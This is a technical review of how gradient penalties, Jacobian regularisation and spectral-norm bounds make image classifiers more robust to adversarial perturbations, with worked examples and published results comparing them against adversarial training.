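# Gradient and Jacobian penalties, spectral normalisation and the robustness of deep networks to input perturbation

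## How a change in the input reaches the output

Gradient penalties, Jacobian penalties and spectral normalisation are ways of training a deep neural network so that a small change to its input causes only a small change to its output. A deep network is a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the correct labels. Most research on these methods concerns image classifiers, where the input x is a list of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the output is a list of scores, or logits, one for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

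Ordinary training does not directly limit how fast the scores can change as x moves away from a training image. The methods add such a limit, and differ mainly in whether they place it on the derivatives of the loss, the derivatives of the scores, or the weight matrices. Researchers have hoped that the limit would make networks more resistant to deliberately altered inputs and more accurate on new data.

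### Adversarial examples and budgets

Much of the interest in altered inputs comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input with a hardly visible change that makes a network misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce it while keeping every pixel in the valid range. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich". Random noise was far less harmful. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable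 but left about half of the predictions correct. Security researchers had already been asking similar questions. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Biggio and colleagues independently showed that an attacker could evade other kinds of classifier by solving a minimisation problem.

To compare results, researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change they allow, and a norm in which to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an ℓ∞ budget allows every pixel to change by up to ε at once. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image changes by 0.1, the perturbation measures 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2, so the same ε means very different things in the two norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness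 of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human perception exactly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple reason why tiny changes in the input can change the output a lot. A linear unit multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. Moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign therefore changes the output by ε times the number of pixels times the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the output changes by about 39, although no pixel has moved by more than 0.1. The change is large because the input has many dimensions, and it doesn't require any nonlinearity.

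### Four attacks and three accuracies

The same argument leads to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). An attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of one network to 89.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size, moving the result to the nearest point inside the budget after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from many random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They also used PGD in a defence called adversarial training, in which the attack alters each training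 input to raise the loss and the optimiser then lowers the loss on the altered input.

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, without fixing ε in advance. It minimises the perturbation's size plus a constant times a term that compares the target class's score with the highest of the others. Carlini and Wagner tested it on networks trained with defensive distillation, a method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and it succeeded on every image.

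That episode was typical, so later work relies on a standard set of attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for a nearby decision boundary, and an attack that needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. PGD with a fixed step had also sometimes failed, which weakens the earlier hope that it could stand in for every gradient-based attack.

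Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a stated attack has altered the inputs within the budget. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the prediction. The true share of inputs that remain correctly classified under every change within the budget lies between robust and certified accuracy. Robust accuracy can overstate it because a better attack may succeed where the stated one failed. An input may also resist every such change without a proof having been found, so certified accuracy can understate it.

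### Derivatives, norms and Lipschitz constants

The input-output Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input. The entry in row c and column i is the rate at which the score of class c changes as pixel i changes. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, start from the first-order expansion

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ,

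in which f(x) is the list of scores and δ a small perturbation. The size of J(x) therefore governs how much the scores can move close to x.

The loss-input gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities p, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class y. The chain rule then gives

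∇ₓ loss = J(x)ᵀ(p − e_y),

where e_y is the vector with a 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere. The loss-input gradient is thus a weighted mixture of the rows of the Jacobian, and the weights depend on the label and on how confident the prediction is. If the probability of the correct class is nearly 1, all the weights are nearly 0, and the gradient can vanish even where the Jacobian is large.

The spectral norm and the Frobenius norm are two measures of a matrix's size. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length, and it equals the largest singular value. A matrix turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the sphere along the ellipsoid's axes. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular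 values. It is always at least as large as the spectral norm because it includes every singular value, not only the largest.

A Lipschitz constant extends this from a single matrix to a whole function. The global Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for all pairs of inputs. A local constant satisfies the same inequality only for pairs within some region, such as a small ball around one image, and so can be much smaller. Unless another norm is named, lengths here are Euclidean. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use an old theorem of Rademacher to connect the constant with the Jacobian: L equals the largest spectral norm that J(x) takes at any x where the derivative exists. The definitions apply to the scores before softmax. Softmax itself has a Lipschitz constant of only ½, as Luo, McDermott and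 O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove, correcting the value of 1 in earlier work.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. The margin and a Lipschitz bound together give a certified radius, a distance from the input within which the prediction cannot change. A large margin alone does not guarantee this, because the scores may change quickly with the input.

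### The chain rule in a ReLU network

The commonest nonlinear function in these networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with 0. Its slope is therefore 1 or 0. For a given input, each unit is either on, passing its value through unchanged, or off. Collect the slopes of layer ℓ in a diagonal matrix Dℓ(x) with ones for the units that are on and zeros for the rest. For a network with K weight matrices and a ReLU after each one but the last, the chain rule gives

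J(x) = W_K D_{K−1}(x) W_{K−1} … D₁(x) W₁.

If a small change in x switches no unit on or off, every D stays the same, and so does J(x). The input space therefore splits into regions, and within each region the network is a linear function plus a constant.

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, derive the central bound from this formula. The spectral norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their spectral norms, and a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones has a spectral norm of at most 1. Hence

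‖J(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖W_K‖₂ · ‖W_{K−1}‖₂ · … · ‖W₁‖₂.

The right-hand side does not contain x. It bounds the Jacobian in every region at once, and therefore bounds the global Lipschitz constant.

Szegedy and colleagues had already reached this product in 2013 by another route. They treated the network as a sequence of operators, bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer, and multiplied the bounds. For AlexNet's eight weight layers, they computed bounds from 2.75 to 11, whose product is roughly 790,000. They noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples with small perturbations, but a large one does not show that any exist. They also suggested penalising each layer's bound, and methods that limit spectral norms grew out of this idea.

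The formula can fail at the boundaries between regions, where a ReLU's input is exactly 0 and its derivative is undefined. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, give the example of the identity function written as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but software that sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0 computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. They prove that such errors can arise only for a set of weight values of measure zero, so the formula is reliable in practice.

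### A two-layer example

Let the first weight matrix be W₁ = diag(2, 1), the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. A ReLU follows, then the second weight matrix W₂ = diag(1, 3). At x = (1, 1) the first layer gives (2, 1). Both entries are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing, and the second layer gives the scores (2, 3). The network therefore predicts class 2, with a margin of 1 if that is the correct class.

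Both units are on, so D₁ is the identity matrix and J(x) = W₂W₁ = diag(2, 3). Its spectral norm is 3 and its Frobenius norm is √(4 + 9) ≈ 3.61. The weight matrices have spectral norms of 2 and 3, whose product, 6, is twice the spectral norm of J(x), because W₁ stretches most along the first coordinate and W₂ along the second, so no direction is stretched by both factors. The signs of the two inputs determine the region and therefore the Jacobian.

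| Region | Jacobian | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | diag(2, 3) | 3 | 3.61 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | diag(2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | diag(0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | zero matrix | 0 | 0 |

The global Lipschitz constant is 3, the largest of the spectral norms, while the local constant varies by region from 0 to 3.

Softmax turns this network's scores of (2, 3) into probabilities of about 0.27 and 0.73. If the label is class 2, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is about (0.54, −0.81), with length 0.97. An FGSM attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so with ε = 0.25 it moves the input to (1.25, 0.75). The scores there are (2.5, 2.25), and the prediction switches to class 1. Any ℓ∞ budget above 0.2 is enough to change the prediction, and the decision boundary is about 0.28 away in ℓ2 distance.

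Multiplying W₂ by 10 changes the scores at (1, 1) to (20, 30) but does not move the decision boundary, so the network is no more robust. The spectral norm of the Jacobian rises from 3 to 30, but the length of the loss-input gradient falls from 0.97 to about 0.0016, because the probability of class 2 is now almost exactly 1. Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published defence for small colour images. Its gradients were zero in almost every coordinate, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant. This is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become uninformative to an attacker while its decisions are no harder to change.

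### How loose the product is

In the example the product overshoots by a factor of 2. The error can grow with depth, since each additional layer may add misalignment. Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks on inputs with only two coordinates, where a grid search comes close to the true constant. With 4 layers the product was 33, against about 6.6 from the search. With 10 layers it was 19,248, against about 17. A refined bound that treats neighbouring layers in pairs reduced 19,248 to 2,463, which is still far above 17. Scaman and Virmaux also analysed an idealised case in which each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random. In that case, each ReLU layer lowers the true constant relative to the product by a further factor of about π. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, concludes that local constants deserve study alongside global ones.

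Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is impractical for large networks. Scaman and Virmaux proved the problem NP-hard even for two weight layers, so no polynomial-time general algorithm exists unless P = NP. Jordan and Dimakis showed, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that a recent result by Froese and colleagues makes approximation within any factor NP-hard for three-layer networks. Jordan and Dimakis also wrote an exact algorithm, which is useful for checking other estimates on small networks, but its running time can grow exponentially. Some networks have no finite Lipschitz constant. The standard attention layer,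 the core component of language models, multiplies its input by itself, and Brau and colleagues explain that its Jacobian is therefore unbounded.

### Four things to limit

A designer who wants a less sensitive network can act on the loss-input gradient, the Jacobian, the spectral norms of the weights, or the Lipschitz constant of the network as a whole. For a ReLU classifier with cross-entropy loss, one chain of inequalities connects them:

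‖∇ₓ loss‖₂ ≤ √2 ‖J(x)‖₂ ≤ √2 L ≤ √2 ‖W_K‖₂ · … · ‖W₁‖₂.

The factor √2 is the greatest possible length of p − e_y. In the two-layer example, the four terms are 0.97, 4.24, 4.24 and 8.49. An upper bound on any term also bounds every term to its left, but not necessarily those to its right, as the rescaled network showed.

Penalties on the loss-input gradient or the Jacobian act on the function itself, so they don't penalise stretching that never reaches the output, but training can apply them only at the inputs it uses. Limits on the weight norms hold for every possible input, but the resulting bound may be thousands of times too large. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network matters most for a proof, but nobody can compute it for a large network after training. The usual approach is therefore to fix a bound in advance by composing layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

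## Penalising the gradient of the loss

The loss-input gradient takes the least computation of the four quantities. Ordinary training already sends the derivative of the loss backwards through every layer to adjust the weights. One more multiplication, by the transpose of the first weight matrix, gives the derivative with respect to the input. A gradient penalty adds the size of this derivative to the training loss, so training favours weights that keep it small.

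### Double backpropagation

The method is more than twenty years older than the term "adversarial example". Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, wanted a network to read new characters more accurately. They reasoned that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output, so they added a term to the loss that grows with the derivatives of the original loss with respect to the input. They called the algorithm double backpropagation because training differentiates twice, first with respect to the input and then with respect to the weights. It improved accuracy on test characters. A year later they found that it also produced smaller weights, which kept the neurons in the linear part of their range more of the time.

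Drucker and Le Cun used a squared error as their loss. With cross-entropy in its place, the training objective becomes

loss(x, y) + λ ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y)‖₂²,

where the number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, limits the derivatives only indirectly. Random noise added to the training inputs has a similar effect on average, but double backpropagation computes the term directly and so needs no sampling.

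### The worst loss within a budget

The penalty is relevant to attacks because an attacker who changes the input x by a small δ raises the loss by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x. This product is the sum over all pixels of each pixel's derivative times its change, and the largest value the attacker can give it depends on the norm that limits δ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, every pixel can move by ε whatever the others do. The best choice moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign, which is the FGSM step, and the sum is then ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), or ε times the ℓ1 norm of g. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best δ points along g, and the loss rises by ε times the ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total change over all pixels, the attacker should spend everything on the pixel with the largest derivative. All three cases fit one formula:

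max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + ε ‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive this formula and use it to choose the penalty. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient is the appropriate penalty for ℓ∞ attacks, while Drucker and Le Cun's ℓ2 norm suits ℓ2 attacks.

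In the two-layer example, the gradient at x = (1, 1) is (0.538, −0.807), whose ℓ1 norm is 1.34. The formula therefore predicts that an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by 1.34ε. The true rise is larger, and the error grows with the budget:

| ε | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0134 | 0.0137 |
| 0.1 | 0.134 | 0.161 |
| 0.25 | 0.336 | 0.513 |

The network is exactly linear over this range, so the error comes entirely from the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. In a deeper network, the Jacobian would usually change over the range as well.

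The formula also explains why random noise does much less harm than the attack. If each pixel moves by ε up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the loss typically changes by only ε times the ℓ2 norm of g. For 784 pixels with derivatives of equal size, the ℓ1 norm is 28 times the ℓ2 norm, so the attack changes the loss 28 times as much as typical noise of the same size.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues go on to connect the penalty with adversarial training. Suppose that training uses the average of the loss on the clean input and the loss on the attacked input. Substituting the formula for the attacked loss gives

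½ loss(x) + ½ loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + (ε/2) ‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖_q.

To first order, training on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM examples is the same as adding an ℓ1 gradient penalty with weight ε/2.

The calculation gives the norm of the gradient, whereas Drucker and Le Cun penalised its square. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, obtain the square by replacing the fixed limit on the attacker's change with a penalty on its size. Suppose that the attacker may make a change of any size r, but r²/(2c) is subtracted from the resulting increase in loss, for some constant c. Ignoring curvature, the attacker gains r‖g‖ − r²/(2c), where ‖g‖ is the dual norm of the gradient. This gain is largest when r = c‖g‖, where it equals (c/2)‖g‖². Finlay and Oberman prefer the penalty on size because a fixed limit can miss an attack that would succeed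 just outside it.

### The training step and its cost

With a batch of training images, one step of double backpropagation goes as follows.

1. Run the network forwards on x and compute the loss.
2. Run backwards to the input to obtain g, and keep a record of every operation in this backward pass.
3. Multiply the chosen norm of g by λ and add the result to the loss.
4. Differentiate the sum with respect to the weights, going back through the record from step 2 as well as the forward pass from step 1, and let the optimiser update the weights.

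The penalty takes extra compute because training must record the gradient computation and differentiate through it. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) count five passes through the network per batch with the penalty, against two for ordinary training. Adversarial training with three PGD steps takes eight, since each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass and the weight update needs two more. Their measured times agree with these counts. On eight V100 GPUs, a batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 with the penalty and 2.94 with adversarial training, so training with the penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training.

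These steps do not prevent the optimiser from lowering the penalty by gradient masking, for instance by making the network more confident without making its decisions harder to change.

### Early tests against attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, applied double backpropagation to adversarial robustness. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces), and compared the squared ℓ2 penalty with adversarial training and defensive distillation. Training with the penalty took slightly more than twice as long per batch as ordinary training, and their version of adversarial training took about three times as long.

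Ross and Doshi-Velez tested every network on FGSM examples computed on that network and on examples transferred from each of the others. The penalty did well against transferred examples on all three data sets. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the value it was trained with, and the penalty was generally better above that. However, the gradient-penalised networks were still vulnerable to an attacker with full access to the network. The choice of λ favoured the transfer results, because they picked the value with the highest accuracy on transferred FGSM examples among those that kept nearly all of the clean accuracy. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training worked better than either alone.

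Their comparison with distillation shows a clear case of gradient masking. The distilled networks' gradients on MNIST and notMNIST were small enough to round to zero, so FGSM left the images unchanged. When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong label, the gradients were no longer zero and the networks no longer appeared robust.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also noticed that successful attacks on a gradient-penalised network often made the image look like the new label. They showed altered digits to 11 people and asked which digit each image most plausibly showed. On MNIST, people chose the attacker's target for 16.4% of the images that fooled the gradient-penalised network, against 2.0% for an ordinary network and none for a distilled one. On SVHN the shares were 46.3%, 40.0% and 1.7%. The study was small. People also judged whether the networks' mistakes were unreasonable, and the differences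 between the penalised and ordinary networks on this measure had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. The study left out adversarially trained networks, so we can't tell from it whether the effect is specific to the penalty.

### Gradient size and image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran the more direct test of the first-order theory. They trained networks of one design on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, using ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training in the matching norms, and adversarial training with seven PGD steps. They varied the strength of each method and measured the average gradient, the clean accuracy and the share of predictions that an attack could change. After they rescaled ε to account for the different norms, the curves for penalties and adversarial training nearly coincided, and all the methods gave about the same trade-off between accuracy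 and vulnerability. The choice between ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties mattered little because the two gradient norms were nearly proportional across all the networks.

This is good evidence for the theory at small budgets. The attack in this experiment could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, about 1.3/255, while later tests on CIFAR-10 usually allow 8/255. The first-order approximation could be much less accurate at the larger budget.

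Their paper also explains why large images are harder to defend. Designers usually draw a network's initial weights at random with a variance of one over the number of inputs to each unit, so that signals keep their size from layer to layer. If one unit takes in all d pixel values, a typical weight, and so a typical derivative, is about 1/√d in size. An ℓ∞ attack can shift every value by ε, and the d effects add up to a change of about ε√d in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that the change would grow in proportion to d, because they held the size of the weights fixed. With the 1/√d scaling, the same ε has about 14 times as much effect on a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, as on an MNIST digit, which has 784.

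Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the √d growth holds for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks with standard random weights, almost regardless of the architecture. Because training changes the weights, they also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. Vulnerability grew with image size even though the larger images contained no new information, which suggests that the network, not the data, is the cause. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training reduced the growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had started to fall.

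As training went on, the average gradient fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap widened with image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training points, gradients may return to what they were at initialisation.

### Finite differences

Double backpropagation was too slow and cumbersome for the large networks of 2019, according to Finlay and Oberman, who replaced it with an approximation. They first compute the gradient g in the ordinary way and divide it by its length to get a direction d. They then treat d as a constant and estimate the size of the gradient from the change in the loss over a short step h in that direction:

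‖g‖₂² ≈ ((loss(x + hd) − loss(x)) / h)².

The right-hand side contains only values of the loss, so a standard backward pass can differentiate it with respect to the weights. For an ℓ1 penalty, each entry of d is instead the sign of the corresponding derivative, divided by the square root of the number of inputs. Finlay and Oberman used h = 0.01 and found the method about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

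In the two-layer example, the estimated length of the gradient is 0.983 and the true length is 0.970. The difference comes from the curvature of the loss between x and x + hd. Finlay and Oberman see this error as useful because lowering the estimate also lowers the curvature.

Curvature matters because the first-order argument, applied to the margin instead of the cross-entropy, holds only up to an error. A perturbation of size ε can lower the margin by at most ε times the dual norm of the margin's gradient, plus a term ω(ε) for the departure from linearity. If the margin exceeds this sum, no perturbation of that size can change the prediction. At (1, 1) in the example, the margin is 1, its gradient is (−2, 3) with an ℓ1 norm of 5, and the network is linear nearby, so the prediction is safe up to an ℓ∞ distance of 1/5 = 0.2, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. A robust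 network therefore needs a large margin, a small gradient and a small error term, but the penalty directly addresses only the gradient. For real networks, Finlay and Oberman could only estimate ω(ε) by sampling, and the resulting bound failed on some test images.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ReLU network and four kinds of attack, one of them gradient-free, and kept the most successful attack on each of 1,000 images. Converted from their error rates, the accuracies in per cent were:

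| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| Seven-step adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Seven-step adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about five points more robust than the gradient penalty, which fits the network adversarially trained at 2/255. The network trained at 8/255 was nearly 13 points ahead at that budget, but it lost more than 7 points of clean accuracy. Training with the penalty took less than half as long as training either network.

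Finlay and Oberman's larger claim was that the method scales to ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Training a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, on four consumer graphics cards took about 34 hours with a squared ℓ2 penalty and 20 hours without it. They counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. On this lenient measure, the penalty lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 89.7% and raised accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was still only 4.1%. They lacked the resources to run multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet for comparison, so the experiment shows that the penalty is practical at that scale but not that it is competitive.

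*Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) still uses the finite-difference trick to train an image generator alongside a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Gradient penalties on the second network help to stabilise training, and finite differences avoid the extra computation of double backpropagation.

### A vision transformer on ImageNet

For several years, the usual view was that gradient penalties couldn't compete with adversarial training on large data sets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed that with an unusually plain version of the method. Their objective is

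0.8 · loss + 1.2 · (ε/σ) ‖∇ₓ loss‖₁, with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225.

The division by σ accounts for the network receiving pixel values divided by their standard deviation. The second term is then 1.2 times the first-order rise in the loss under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε. Relative to the weight on the clean loss, this is equivalent to penalising the rise under an attack of size 1.5ε, or 6/255.

They applied it to Swin-B, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and uses attention layers to combine information from different patches. Training started from a network already trained on ImageNet and ran for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The comparison was with the best available recipe for adversarial training, using three PGD steps at 4/255 from the same starting point. These are the percentages of images classified correctly, with AutoAttack as the attack:

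| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

The network trained with the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation, without training on any attacked images. Raising the weight of the penalty from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that the small gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may make the penalty look better than it is, because adversarial training used perturbations of 4/255 and might have done better at those sizes if trained on smaller ones.

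Because masked gradients have been a problem in the past, the checks on the attack matter as much as the reported robust accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the number of iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based parts, which raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02 points. A version of AutoAttack with additional attacks raised it by 0.08 points. Adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network were weaker than direct attacks, and accuracy fell smoothly to zero as ε grew. When gradients are masked, at least one of these checks usually fails.

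Single-step FGSM training with random starting points should behave like the penalty to first order. On the same network, it was only slightly worse for about 40 epochs but then collapsed. At epoch 57, the network classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but fewer than 10% under PGD with 100 steps, so it had learned to resist little beyond the single-step attack. Training with the penalty did not collapse.

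The remaining 4.5-point gap between the penalty and adversarial training seems to come from how the loss behaves away from the clean images. At the clean images, the network trained with the penalty and the adversarially trained network had nearly identical gradient norms and curvature. Along the path to an attacked image, both quantities grew faster in the network trained with the penalty. Training the adversarially trained network for one more epoch, with the penalty applied at attacked images, gave 56.5% robust accuracy, slightly above adversarial training alone.

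Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. With a smaller residual network at 8/255, the penalty reached 77.7% clean and 39.6% AutoAttack accuracy, and adversarial training reached 69.8% and 42.1%. Compared with adversarial training, the penalty gave 2.5 points less robust accuracy and 7.9 points more clean accuracy.

### Smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute most of the difference from earlier work to the activation function. Swin-B uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, while the networks in earlier studies mostly used ReLU. To test this, they took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or with SiLU, another smooth function. The replacement destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained every version, including the one with ReLU, for three epochs. They then trained copies of each for 50 epochs with the penalty and with adversarial training. Accuracies are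 in per cent, with AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 | 60.6 | 33.4 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points in networks trained with the gradient penalty and by 1 point in adversarially trained networks. The penalty also severely reduced the clean accuracy of ReLU networks.

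Their explanation is that the gradient of a ReLU network is not itself differentiable. Gradient descent is therefore not guaranteed to lower a penalty on that gradient when the gradient jumps. For example, the derivative of ReLU(wx + b) with respect to x is w when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the squared penalty is w² or 0. A small change in b does not affect either value, although b determines where the unit switches on. With GELU, the slope varies smoothly. At w = 1 and wx + b = 0, the slope is 0.5, the squared penalty is 0.25, and the penalty's derivative with respect to b is about 0.8, so gradient descent on the penalty changes b.

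*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which penalises a score's gradient to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading feature, derives the same fact for networks of any depth. The on-off pattern of the ReLUs is constant almost everywhere, so the penalty gives no gradient to the biases, the constants that each layer adds. Penalising the loss's gradient instead does give the biases a gradient, through the softmax probabilities, but that gradient doesn't account for where the units switch. An update can therefore lower the penalty for the current pattern but also turn on units that raise it again.

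Gradient penalties can work with ReLU. Finlay and Oberman used ReLU networks throughout and gained considerable robustness on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that their finite-difference step evaluates the loss at a second point, where some units may already have switched, so the training signal includes some of the effect of switching. Their penalty may also have been weaker. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed that a ReLU ResNet-50 could not tolerate double backpropagation at the penalty strength their smooth networks needed for good robustness at 4/255.

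The optimiser was a second obstacle. The size of the gradient changes drastically in the first stage of training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a non-adaptive optimiser or an overly high learning rate could make accuracy crash even on smooth networks. They used an optimiser of the Adam family, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. For Swin-B they also started with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, used half the peak learning rate of the adversarial training recipe and phased in the penalty over five epochs. They suspect that earlier studies may have failed partly because they did not take such precautions.

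### Gradients that follow the edges of objects

The loss-input gradients of robust networks also resemble the input when drawn as an image, with most of the gradient along the edges of objects, while those of ordinary networks look close to noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this by correlating the logarithm of the gradient's size at each pixel with the logarithm of the local edge strength. The correlation was −0.44 for the ordinary Swin-B and +0.57 for both robust versions.

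To test whether this pattern causes robustness or is only a by-product of it, they trained a network to produce the pattern. Their edge regulariser picks a class at random, favouring likelier classes, and takes the derivative of that class's score with respect to the input, which is one row of the Jacobian. It rewards high cosine similarity between this row and a map of the image's edges. Cosine similarity depends on a vector's direction, not its length, so the term does not penalise large gradients. The resulting network had 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255, the latter about 60% of what adversarial training achieved.

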